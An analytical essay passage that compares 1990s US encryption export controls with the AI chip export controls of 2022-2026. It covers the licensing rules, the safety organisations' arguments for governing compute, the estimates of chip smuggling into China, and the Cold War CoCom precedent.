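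The cypherpunks objected to the controls on grounds of privacy and liberty, and some opponents challenged them in court as a restriction on free speech. In Congress, opponents also made practical arguments. In September 1997 the House Commerce Committee debated a bill to relax export controls, the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act. Michael Oxley, a Republican and former FBI agent, wanted to guarantee the police access to encrypted messages. Blue Owl Group's *From PGP To ChatGPT* reproduces a report of the debate by Brock Meeks of MSNBC, who plainly opposed Oxley. Oxley warned of drug traffickers, terrorists and child pornographers. Ed Markey, a Democrat, replied that criminals would avoid any encryption the government could read, that hackers would find the back door, and that foreign companies would not buy products containing one. Oxley lost, but Congress never passed the bill,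 and the executive branch relaxed the controls instead.

### From 56 bits to no limit, 1996 to 2000

At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export control list. The department's licensing office, the Bureau of Export Administration, put the change into effect with *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). The bureau later became the Bureau of Industry and Security, which now runs the controls on AI chips. The transfer gave industry less than it seemed to, because the president's order exempted encryption from the usual requirement to consider whether comparable products were available abroad.

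As part of the move, the government let firms export somewhat stronger products, with 56-bit keys, for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a form of key escrow. Firms had to show progress every six months to renew the permission. After the two years, the government expected easy export of 56-bit products to depend on built-in key recovery. Many companies doubted that foreign customers would buy products whose recovery keys an American court could demand.

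The administration gave up the condition in September 1998, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a small non-profit organisation, broke DES, showing that its 56-bit key was too short. Under the new policy, firms could export 56-bit products after a single technical review, and stronger ones to certain customers, including banks, health providers and online merchants. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Correction to Encryption Items* (1999) dates the rule that carried out this policy to 31 December 1998.

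In September 1999 the White House announced a much larger change, which took effect on 14 January 2000. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000) let American companies sell encryption of any key length to private individuals and firms abroad without a licence, once the bureau had reviewed the product. A company could generally go ahead if the bureau had not objected within 30 days of a complete application. Retail products could also go to foreign governments. Programmers could post open-source encryption code on the internet without a review and without screening the people who downloaded it, as long as they emailed the bureau the address or a copy, which would have made the investigation of Zimmermann pointless.

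The government still required a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments. It also required reports on certain sales and kept its embargoes on seven states it accused of supporting terrorism, including Iran and North Korea. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the 30-day wait and the special rules for government buyers on exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

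The administration presented the new policy as serving law enforcement, national security, privacy and electronic commerce together, and did not admit that the earlier one had failed. The change probably came from several pressures. Congress kept producing bills on encryption, and software firms wanted foreign customers. The bureau also noted companies' fears that the European Union might free its own encryption trade, and promised to protect American exporters if that happened. The technical review preserved part of what the intelligence agencies had valued in licensing, because they could still examine each product before it went on sale. The government mainly gave up the power to keep encryption out of ordinary software, which the growth of online shopping was making untenable anyway.

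### What the controls achieved

The National Research Council's committee thought that the controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world. American companies accounted for more than half of world sales of information technology, few foreign firms built encryption into general products, and free programs from the internet were less convenient and had little support. But the committee noticed that encryption was also rare inside the United States, where no law limited it, so perhaps people everywhere did not care much about security. The comparison is imperfect, since the controls had weakened American products as well. The committee thought that both indifference and the controls probably contributed to the low use abroad.

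The controls seem to have done little against the most capable targets. Major powers designed their own ciphers, some of which were unbreakable in practice, and a careful criminal could download PGP. The controls mainly delayed strong encryption for people who used whatever came with their software. This was still a success for an agency that searches bulk traffic, but it depended on exposing the messages of millions of people who were not targets, including many Americans.

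The damage to industry is harder to judge. Lewis claims in *H200*, a critique of American export controls, that foreign firms were displacing US software makers until the government removed the restrictions, and that American firms then outcompeted them, but he gives no figures. In 1996 the committee found that foreign vendors had not yet filled the gap, though it feared that they would. They may have gained ground over the next three years. If American firms recovered as quickly as Lewis suggests, the controls may have cost them some years of sales without doing lasting harm.

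The export rules were still causing security problems years after they were dropped. To serve customers abroad, web servers in the 1990s had to support "export" encryption, including its 512-bit limit on public keys. Many operators never switched it off, and software libraries kept the code so that old programs would still work. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. When a browser requested strong encryption, an attacker between it and the server could change the request to the export version, and a bug in several browsers, including Apple's Safari, made them accept the weak key the server returned. Breaking such a key took hours on rented computers and cost about $100.

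Two months later another team published Logjam, which used the same trick against a different method of agreeing on keys. Many servers shared the same few 512-bit numbers, so an attacker could do about a week of heavy computation on one of them and then break each connection that used it in a minute or so. About 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable, even though browsers in the United States and Europe had supported 128-bit encryption for some 15 years.

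## AI chip export controls and why safety organisations back them

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that had freed most encryption exports in 2000, began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. It has since revised those rules several times, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. Safety organisations have mostly backed the stricter versions, for reasons that officials only partly share.

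### The performance limits of 2022 and 2023

The government had used key length to control encryption, but for AI chips it needed a measure of speed. The bureau multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. Multiplying by the length makes chips comparable, because a chip can usually perform about twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

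Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule included connection speed because training depends on fast links between chips. Nvidia's older A100 scored just under 5,000 and the H100 far more, so both needed licences. Nvidia then made versions with connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold them in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the H800 for one of its language models.

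The bureau decided that its rules had left China with chips that could train models almost as well as the best ones, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. In October 2023 it dropped the connection test, so that any data-centre chip scoring at least 4,800 needed a licence. It also began to control smaller chips with a high enough score per square millimetre, because customers could otherwise have bought many chips under the limit and joined them together. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored only about 2,370 but had very fast memory. The speed of running a trained model depends heavily on how quickly the chip can read the weights from memory, so the H20 was better at this than its score suggests.

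The chip thresholds led American firms to design export versions that fell just within the limits, as the 40-bit limit on encryption keys had in the 1990s. The weak keys exposed customers' messages to anyone with enough computers. Slower chips instead take more time and electricity to do the same work, but buyers can make up some of the difference by buying more of them.

Nvidia's best chips are made in Taiwan and need not pass through the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore claims control over foreign-made chips if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment, which makers of advanced chips can hardly avoid. According to a December 2024 account by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, an application to export to China meets a "presumption of denial", which the exporter must supply enough evidence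 to overcome. The bureau has 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, whereas the State Department had no deadline when it handled encryption. The bureau put the 2022 and 2023 rules into force before the public could comment because it feared that buyers would stockpile chips in the meantime.

The US Commerce Department allows exports of some less powerful chips if the exporter notifies it first, and it must respond within 25 days. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office that such exceptions had precedents, and gave encryption products as one example.

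### The diffusion rule and the H20

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide rule meant to stop Chinese firms from obtaining chips or computing power through third countries. The United States and 18 close partners were exempt from licensing. Most other countries could buy chips up to a limit, and more through data centres that the bureau had approved in advance. Licence applications for exports to China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025 and in July published a plan to promote exports of American chips, models and software to friendly countries.

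In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia to apply for a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. By August it had approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that this arrangement might be illegal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a statute forbids charging for export licences. Beijing then raised security concerns about the H20 and urged Chinese firms to avoid it. In the 1990s American companies had feared that encryption export controls would drive foreign customers to foreign suppliers, but in this case the Chinese government was pushing its own firms towards other suppliers just after Washington had agreed to the sales.

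### H200 licences and the 2026 defence bill

According to the legal news service JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 and AMD the MI325X to China in return for a 25 per cent fee. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried out the decision on 15 January. The bureau now reviews applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H100 also falls within those limits, although the 2022 rule was meant to keep it out of China.

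The conditions mostly protect American buyers. An exporter must show that sales to China will not delay orders from customers in the United States or divert factory capacity from them, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The exporter must also provide evidence about how the buyer checks its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of each batch in the United States. Because of the testing requirement, chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States first, where the government can collect its share as an import tariff and avoid calling it an export charge. In a press release, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

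| Chip | Approximate score | Position on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | Licence needed since October 2022; case-by-case review possible since January 2026 |
| H800 | 15,800 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | No licence needed until April 2025; sales approved that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
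| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 to 40,000 | Presumption of denial |

Members of both parties in Congress wanted stricter rules. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described plans to add three bills to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking chips. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and told the United States to respect the market and free trade. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate was stuck in a dispute over military action involving Iran and the size of the budget (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

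In early December 2026 Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair, had given the last approval needed to attach all three measures to the final text of the defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, and the White House could still press for changes. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures will probably become law.

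The sponsors of the AI Overwatch Act want to bar sales of Blackwell-class chips, one generation beyond the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. They also want to stop Chinese firms from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres, and the Commerce Department took a first step towards this with a rule in November 2026. Under the Match Act, American officials would negotiate with allies over chipmaking machines, then impose controls on foreign toolmakers such as ASML of the Netherlands, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Legislators softened one provision, so toolmakers would need permission to service restricted machines already in China instead of being banned from doing so.

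According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act would leave H200 licences in place. But Nvidia has stopped selling the chip to China and has told investors to expect no revenue from there.

The industry is more divided than it was in the 1990s, when software companies and civil libertarians both wanted to end encryption export controls. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got Congress to drop a measure that would have given American customers first refusal on AI chips. The measure's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million lobbying against him. Some of Nvidia's customers, including Anthropic, have campaigned for tighter controls.

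### Why compute looked governable

Safety researchers began to focus on chips by asking which ingredient of AI a government could control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gave the fullest answer. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (a safety-minded research group) and several universities, and included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. They compared computing power with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and argued that it has four useful properties.

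Large AI computing clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in a building that can cover several football fields and needs permits and a power supply. Satellites can usually find such buildings. However, a government could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and a photograph does not show whether the machines inside are training an AI model or running a bank's website.

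Compute is also excludable, so whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and nobody else can use the capacity one developer is using. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms for almost nothing once they are public. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict RSA, the public-key cipher, to show how hard it is to control an algorithm. They also worry that limits on information handicap people who obey the law while doing little about foreigners and criminals. These advocates of governing chips therefore accept much of the cypherpunks' forecast about code, and they chose hardware partly because of it.

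The third property is that people can count chips and measure their speed, which allowed the bureau to set a threshold. Nobody can measure talent this way, and the paper adds that civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control researchers. Finally, very few companies make the chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese firm TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced ones. It relies on machines that only ASML makes and that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia designs more than 90 per cent of data-centre AI processors. The government therefore needs the cooperation of a handful of firms, whereas PGP was spread by volunteers around the world.

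The case for chip controls depends on compute being a major input to AI. The paper reports that the amount used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and that developers paid for it because more compute had reliably produced more capable models. It also argues that governments should intervene before a model exists, because once someone has published or stolen the weights, regulators will struggle to find every copy. Controls on training would apply while developers still need a huge computing installation.

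Sastry and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of this reasoning. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, and a small specialised model, for example in biology, may be dangerous without much compute. They propose leaving consumer hardware and small-scale computing alone and reviewing the list of controlled chips periodically. They argue for governing compute and describe export controls as proof that states already do so, but add that they are not suggesting that the existing policies are "wise or effective".

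### What safety organisations want from the controls

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, has been the most prominent supporter of chip controls among AI developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that well-enforced controls were "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips". He expected them to determine whether the United States alone would have the most powerful AI or an authoritarian rival would have it too. That April the company publicly supported the diffusion rule and asked for more money to enforce it. When the administration allowed H200 sales to China, Amodei compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic supports the controls on safety grounds, but it would also benefit commercially, because it competes with Chinese developers for customers and with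 other companies for chips.

Amodei connected the controls to safety most directly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He argued that if autocracies cannot get chips, democracies gain a buffer of perhaps a few years, which they can use to build powerful AI more carefully. This is probably the most common safety argument for the controls. It depends on the leader choosing to slow down when its lead allows, which export licences do not require. Keeping chips from China also does not address the race among American companies.

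Others want to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and rogue states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed that governments guard advanced chips much as they guard enriched uranium. The comparison fits training a powerful model better than running stolen weights, which takes far fewer chips.

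Some safety researchers want to slow AI everywhere. Sastry and colleagues discuss an annual cap on chip production and a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most of the best chips and release them gradually. If officials judged that AI was moving too fast, they might hold back half of every order for six months. Sastry and colleagues note that society rarely trusts officials with power over the pace of a whole technical field, and they leave open whether it should. Export controls are a poor substitute because, when factories are running at full capacity, a chip that a Chinese company cannot buy goes to another buyer, often an American company. The conditions on H200 sales are meant to put American customers first. The controls may slow Chinese developers while slightly speeding up their rivals.

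The remaining motive is to build tools for later agreements. Two governments that promised to limit training would need to know roughly how many chips the other had and where they were. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry that tracks AI chips from the factory to the final owner, and compare it to verification in arms treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to the Singularity Institute where Yudkowsky worked in 2000, went further in 2025 and drafted an agreement under which the United States, China and others would gather large clusters into monitored sites. Such proposals need inspectors, chip definitions and cooperative manufacturers, all of which export controls help to create. They also need China's consent, which is harder to get because its government sees the controls as an attempt to hold it back.

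American officials had different worries. The bureau's stated concern, according to GAO, was that China could use advanced chips to modernise its armed forces, develop nuclear weapons and spy. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. Because Anthropic also wants an American lead, it and the officials can agree on nearly every clause of a licensing rule, but they want the lead for different purposes. An official who wants the largest possible lead has no reason to give up any of it for the sake of caution. One who treats the controls as leverage may trade them away, as happened in July 2025, when Washington lifted licence requirements on chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume rare-earth exports.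 Safety advocates who wanted the restriction for its own sake gain little from such a trade.

### Disagreement among people worried about AI

Max Tegmark attacked the idea of winning the AI race in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He is president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. *The Hopium Wars* responded to an earlier essay in which Amodei had proposed that a coalition of democracies use its lead, including its control of chips, to prevail. Tegmark objected that nobody knows how to control a superhuman machine, so it hardly matters which side builds it first. His objection undercuts the argument that a lead makes everyone safer, but it does not amount to opposing licences, since a person could want chips restricted and still reject the race.

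Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on extreme risks, questioned in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) whether China was racing for superintelligence. He found little evidence that China's leaders had made it a national goal, and feared that Americans who talked of a race would start one. On this view, the controls are harmful because Beijing will take them as a sign that Washington regards AI as a contest for supremacy. Sastry and colleagues list worsening geopolitical tension first among the drawbacks of denying countries compute. They add that controls give China a stronger incentive to develop its own chips, which would eventually make the controls less effective. They also acknowledge the counterargument that China was already trying to become self-sufficient before 2022.

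A much older model helps explain why people with the same fears disagree. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each able to move faster by skimping on safety. The danger rises with the number of teams, which favours keeping some of them out. It also rises with the enmity between them, meaning how much each would hate to see another win, which counts against a policy that the excluded side sees as hostile. Surprisingly, the danger also rises when the teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind is tempted to neglect safety. This last result is a reason to be wary of chip registries, though a registry might still be worth having if it supported an agreement that ended the race.

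The model does not show which effect is larger in practice. Supporters of controls tend to think that China would compete hard whatever the United States did, so the extra enmity matters little. Opponents think Chinese policy is still open to influence. The controls gained time and did only modest harm if China's leaders were already heading for a race, but they may have helped to start one if not.

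### Influence on the 2022 rules

The official record does not credit safety organisations with the first rule. Commerce officials told GAO that they began drafting it in spring 2022, using public comments from 2018 and information received that January from the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. They also consulted Department of Energy scientists and an industry advisory committee. The idea of restricting China's chip supply predated the rule. The first Trump administration had added Huawei to the bureau's list of restricted foreign companies, and in 2020 extended American control to chips that foreign factories made for the company.

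The better evidence is the careers of the people involved. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work associated with effective altruism, gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He worked on technology and national security at the White House from 2021 until the summer of 2022. Tarun Chhabra, also from the centre, ran technology policy at the National Security Council and later joined Anthropic. Saif Khan also went from the centre to the council. He had written some of the centre's main studies of AI chips and their supply chain, including one that Sastry and colleagues cite.

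These moves put people with ties to the safety community, or at least to its funders, in the office that sent the Commerce Department its information in January 2022. They do not show that fear of runaway AI shaped the rule. The Georgetown centre worked mainly on competition with China, and officials whose salaries a safety funder helped to pay may not share the funder's reasons. Some restriction on advanced chips would probably have come anyway. The centre's alumni may have had more influence on the rule's focus on chips for training AI, and on how precisely the bureau could define those chips.

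## Does the failure of encryption controls predict the failure of chip controls?

Many critics of the 2022 chip rules think Washington already tried export controls with encryption and failed. The analyst James Lewis compares the two directly. He blames the encryption rules for the ground that American software makers lost to foreign ones in the 1990s, and he expects the chip controls to leave China with stronger AI and chip industries.

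### The futility argument

Lewis treats encryption as one of several cases. In the late 1990s the US government blocked satellite exports to China, fearing that launching American satellites was teaching the Chinese to build better rockets. The European Union then subsidised its own makers of satellite parts, and China's Long March rocket became one of the most successful in the world anyway. When Washington refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey built cheaper ones. Foreign makers of both satellites and encryption advertised their products as "ITAR-free", meaning that American arms-export regulations did not apply to them.

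Lewis also describes an earlier attempt to control computer chips. In the 1990s the government limited the speed of processors sold to China, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Buyers could get around the limit by combining several chips that fell under it, and ordinary chips improved so quickly that officials had to keep revising it. Lewis thinks the restriction also encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry.

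He grants that controls have had a few successes, such as with designs for parts of military jet engines, where the knowledge of how to build them is hard to acquire. He also accepts that controls make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products worse, but thinks this gain is too small to make up for the harm to American industry. Whether his argument applies to AI chips therefore depends largely on whether they are more like drones or jet engines.

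Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues instead that, because the technology has changed, controls on hardware are no longer enough on their own. Developers now get better results from the same chips by improving their algorithms, and smugglers supply some of the chips they still need. The article recommends keeping the controls and adding limits on access to models and cloud services.

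The failure of encryption controls predicts the failure of chip controls only if chips share the features that made encryption so hard to contain. Anyone could copy encryption software for free, suppliers in many countries offered it, a competent programmer could write it from a textbook, and it could cross borders unseen.

### Copying a program and making a chip

Volunteers had to scan and correct PGP's printed code only once for anyone abroad to be able to copy it. Each chip, however, needs its own silicon, memory and machine time, and someone who stole Nvidia's complete designs would still have to find a factory able to make the chips.

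Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light, and the finest circuits need ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which China cannot buy. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC uses older machines and prints a single layer in several passes, which is slower and produces more faulty chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against about 224 million for the Taiwanese process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. It expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before 2030. (The nanometre labels are generation names, and smaller is newer.)

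The other shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was producing very little of it at the start of 2026. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, therefore seems to have built one version of its latest chip, the Ascend 950, around slower memory that CXMT could supply in quantity.

Chinese firms are acquiring the skills, however. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War export controls and their lessons for China policy, reports that Huawei has recruited many former employees of ASML and other toolmakers for a large research centre on chipmaking equipment. In 2023 Huawei released a phone, the Mate 60, with a 7-nanometre SMIC chip that many in Washington had expected the controls to prevent. SMIC made the chip on older machines, which Chinese firms were still allowed to buy and had stockpiled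 before America's allies announced their own restrictions. Both examples are evidence that China can make some advanced chips, but not that it can make them cheaply or in large numbers.

### How many chips Huawei can make

In the 1990s, a single good foreign encryption program was a serious argument against export controls, because everybody could use it. By that standard, AI chips are already available outside American control. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which the company planned to ship in the last quarter of 2026, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. It would score roughly 8,000 on the Bureau of Industry and Security's scale, well above the original limit of 4,800.

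But an AI developer needs tens of thousands of chips, and Huawei cannot make enough. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is wider because Nvidia's chips are much faster. In H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed, the estimates are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. This measure ignores memory and software, and Epoch thinks it favors Huawei, whose software is less mature.

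Huawei's output has also depended on foreign parts. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cites congressional testimony that Huawei used shell companies to get about two million chip components from TSMC. Huawei's best 2025 chip also contained memory from South Korean firms, according to a teardown. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026 and estimates that, with Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

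Critics can instead point to Huawei's sales and Nvidia's lost market share in China, which are much what Lewis predicted. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt.

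The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours the controls, answers that Huawei cannot even meet Chinese demand, because allied limits on chipmaking machines keep its production down. It adds that Beijing would reserve its market for Chinese firms whatever America sold. Beijing discouraged purchases of both the H20 and the H200 after Washington had agreed to the sales, which supports the second point. China had also been subsidising its chip industry since 2014, eight years before the broad controls.

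Even so, Alibaba and Tencent would probably have adopted Huawei's chips more slowly if they had been confident of getting Nvidia's. Each model that engineers adapt to Huawei's software also makes the next one easier to adapt. The controls seem to have given Huawei more customers while limiting the chips it can make for them.

### Smuggling

Chips are bulkier than files, but smugglers have still moved a great many. In October 2023 the best guess of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was that only hundreds of controlled AI chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year (CNAS 2023). Its 2025 median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000. Its researchers had found 132 Chinese online listings for controlled chips, and the sellers who gave figures typically claimed to have hundreds in stock. CNAS (2025) warned that such data were "patchy and likely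 unreliable".

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a later, higher estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. The first added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000, and adjusted for false reports and undetected cases. The second multiplied the probable number of black-market dealers in China by their probable sales. The median estimate would be about a third of China's computing power for AI, and the top of the range would be most of it.

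The first route relies heavily on two cases, which account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of diversions. One is based on press reports that a Singaporean cloud company had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. That claim has not been tested in court, and Epoch says it is possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

In the other case, which has gone further, federal prosecutors in March 2026 charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert servers to China. Super Micro is not a defendant. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the indictment describes $2.5 billion of orders through a company in Southeast Asia, of which at least $510 million of servers went to China. One of the three, a contractor,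 has since pleaded guilty. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports prosecutors' allegation that he helped set out dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone.

Other smugglers have copied serial numbers from servers already in China and stuck them on different machines to satisfy inspectors, CSIS analyst Gregory Allen testified to Congress. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that prosecutors announced charges on 1 October 2026 over $300 million of servers allegedly sent through Malaysia and Singapore. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

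These figures show that the size of chips does not make smuggling negligible. Chips still differ from software, because each smuggled chip serves one buyer at a time and can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Smugglers also have to keep supplying new ones. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the big American cloud companies.

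The table compares Epoch AI's estimates. Huawei owns the Horinger centre in Inner Mongolia, and SpaceX owns Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China, total to the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.2 million |
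| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 |

Outsiders know less about China's computing power than the table suggests. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

### DeepSeek and better algorithms

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Investors were alarmed by how little hardware it seemed to have needed, and Nvidia's market value fell by about $600 billion in a day. Many people concluded that the chip controls had failed, or had even helped China by forcing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently.

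DeepSeek's hardware is poor evidence that chip controls fail. The company had used H800s, which were legal to export until October 2023, and its engineers worked around the slower connections between the chips. That workaround is evidence against the 2022 limit on connection speed, which the Bureau of Industry and Security had already dropped, more than against limits on computing speed.

DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, is a better test. DeepSeek tuned it for Huawei's chips and runs it on them. V4 has up to a trillion weights but uses only about 37 billion at a time, which suits a chip with limited computing power. But running a model is easier than training one, and The Straits Times reports that the leading Chinese laboratories still depend on Nvidia's chips for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* blames buggy and badly documented Chinese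 software as well as the manufacturing problems.

By some measures, Chinese models are now very close to American ones. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Time, citing Epoch AI, puts the average lag at seven months. These gaps are small given that the United States has many times as much computing power as China.

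James Sanders, of the Center for a New American Security, told The Cipher Brief that pushing the frontier forward takes more and more computing power, while reaching a level somebody else has already reached takes less every year. A country with fewer chips can therefore follow closely but not lead. Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington group, added that a developer at the frontier needs both efficient algorithms and raw computing power, and can't substitute one for the other.

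Algorithms also spread as easily as ciphers did. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so American developers can study its methods and apply them on much larger clusters. The encryption precedent fits this part of AI well. A ban on exporting ideas about efficient training would presumably work no better than the ban on exporting PGP did. Because algorithms spread so easily, chip scarcity gives Chinese developers a lasting advantage only if they keep their discoveries to themselves.

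However, test scores don't measure how much a country can do with its models. Running a million copies of a model at once takes a lot of chips, so the shortage of hardware still matters even if the best Chinese model is as good as the best American one.

### CoCom, the Cold War controls on goods

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, is probably a better precedent than the encryption rules because it covered manufactured goods such as computers and machine tools. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep such goods from the Soviet bloc, and it lasted until 1994. Its members, which included Japan and most of NATO, met in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods, but no treaty bound them.

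The Soviet Union got much of what it wanted anyway. The KGB had a department for acquiring Western technology, with about a thousand agents worldwide by the early 1980s, and other goods arrived through dummy companies and third countries. Using papers from a defector, the US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut America's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The department wanted tighter controls, so it had some reason to give a high estimate of the loss.

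In the most notorious case, Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state firm Kongsberg sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused at first, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

Historians disagree about what CoCom achieved. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". (Girish Sastry was also the lead author of the 2024 paper on governing compute.) Yet they call its results mixed and advise modest expectations of the chip controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years, but gives more weight to the failings of the Soviet economy. Managers who had to meet quotas had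 little reason to adopt new technology. Soviet staff at one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say that the valve should be turned three times anticlockwise with both hands. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all be trying to get the same IBM computer.

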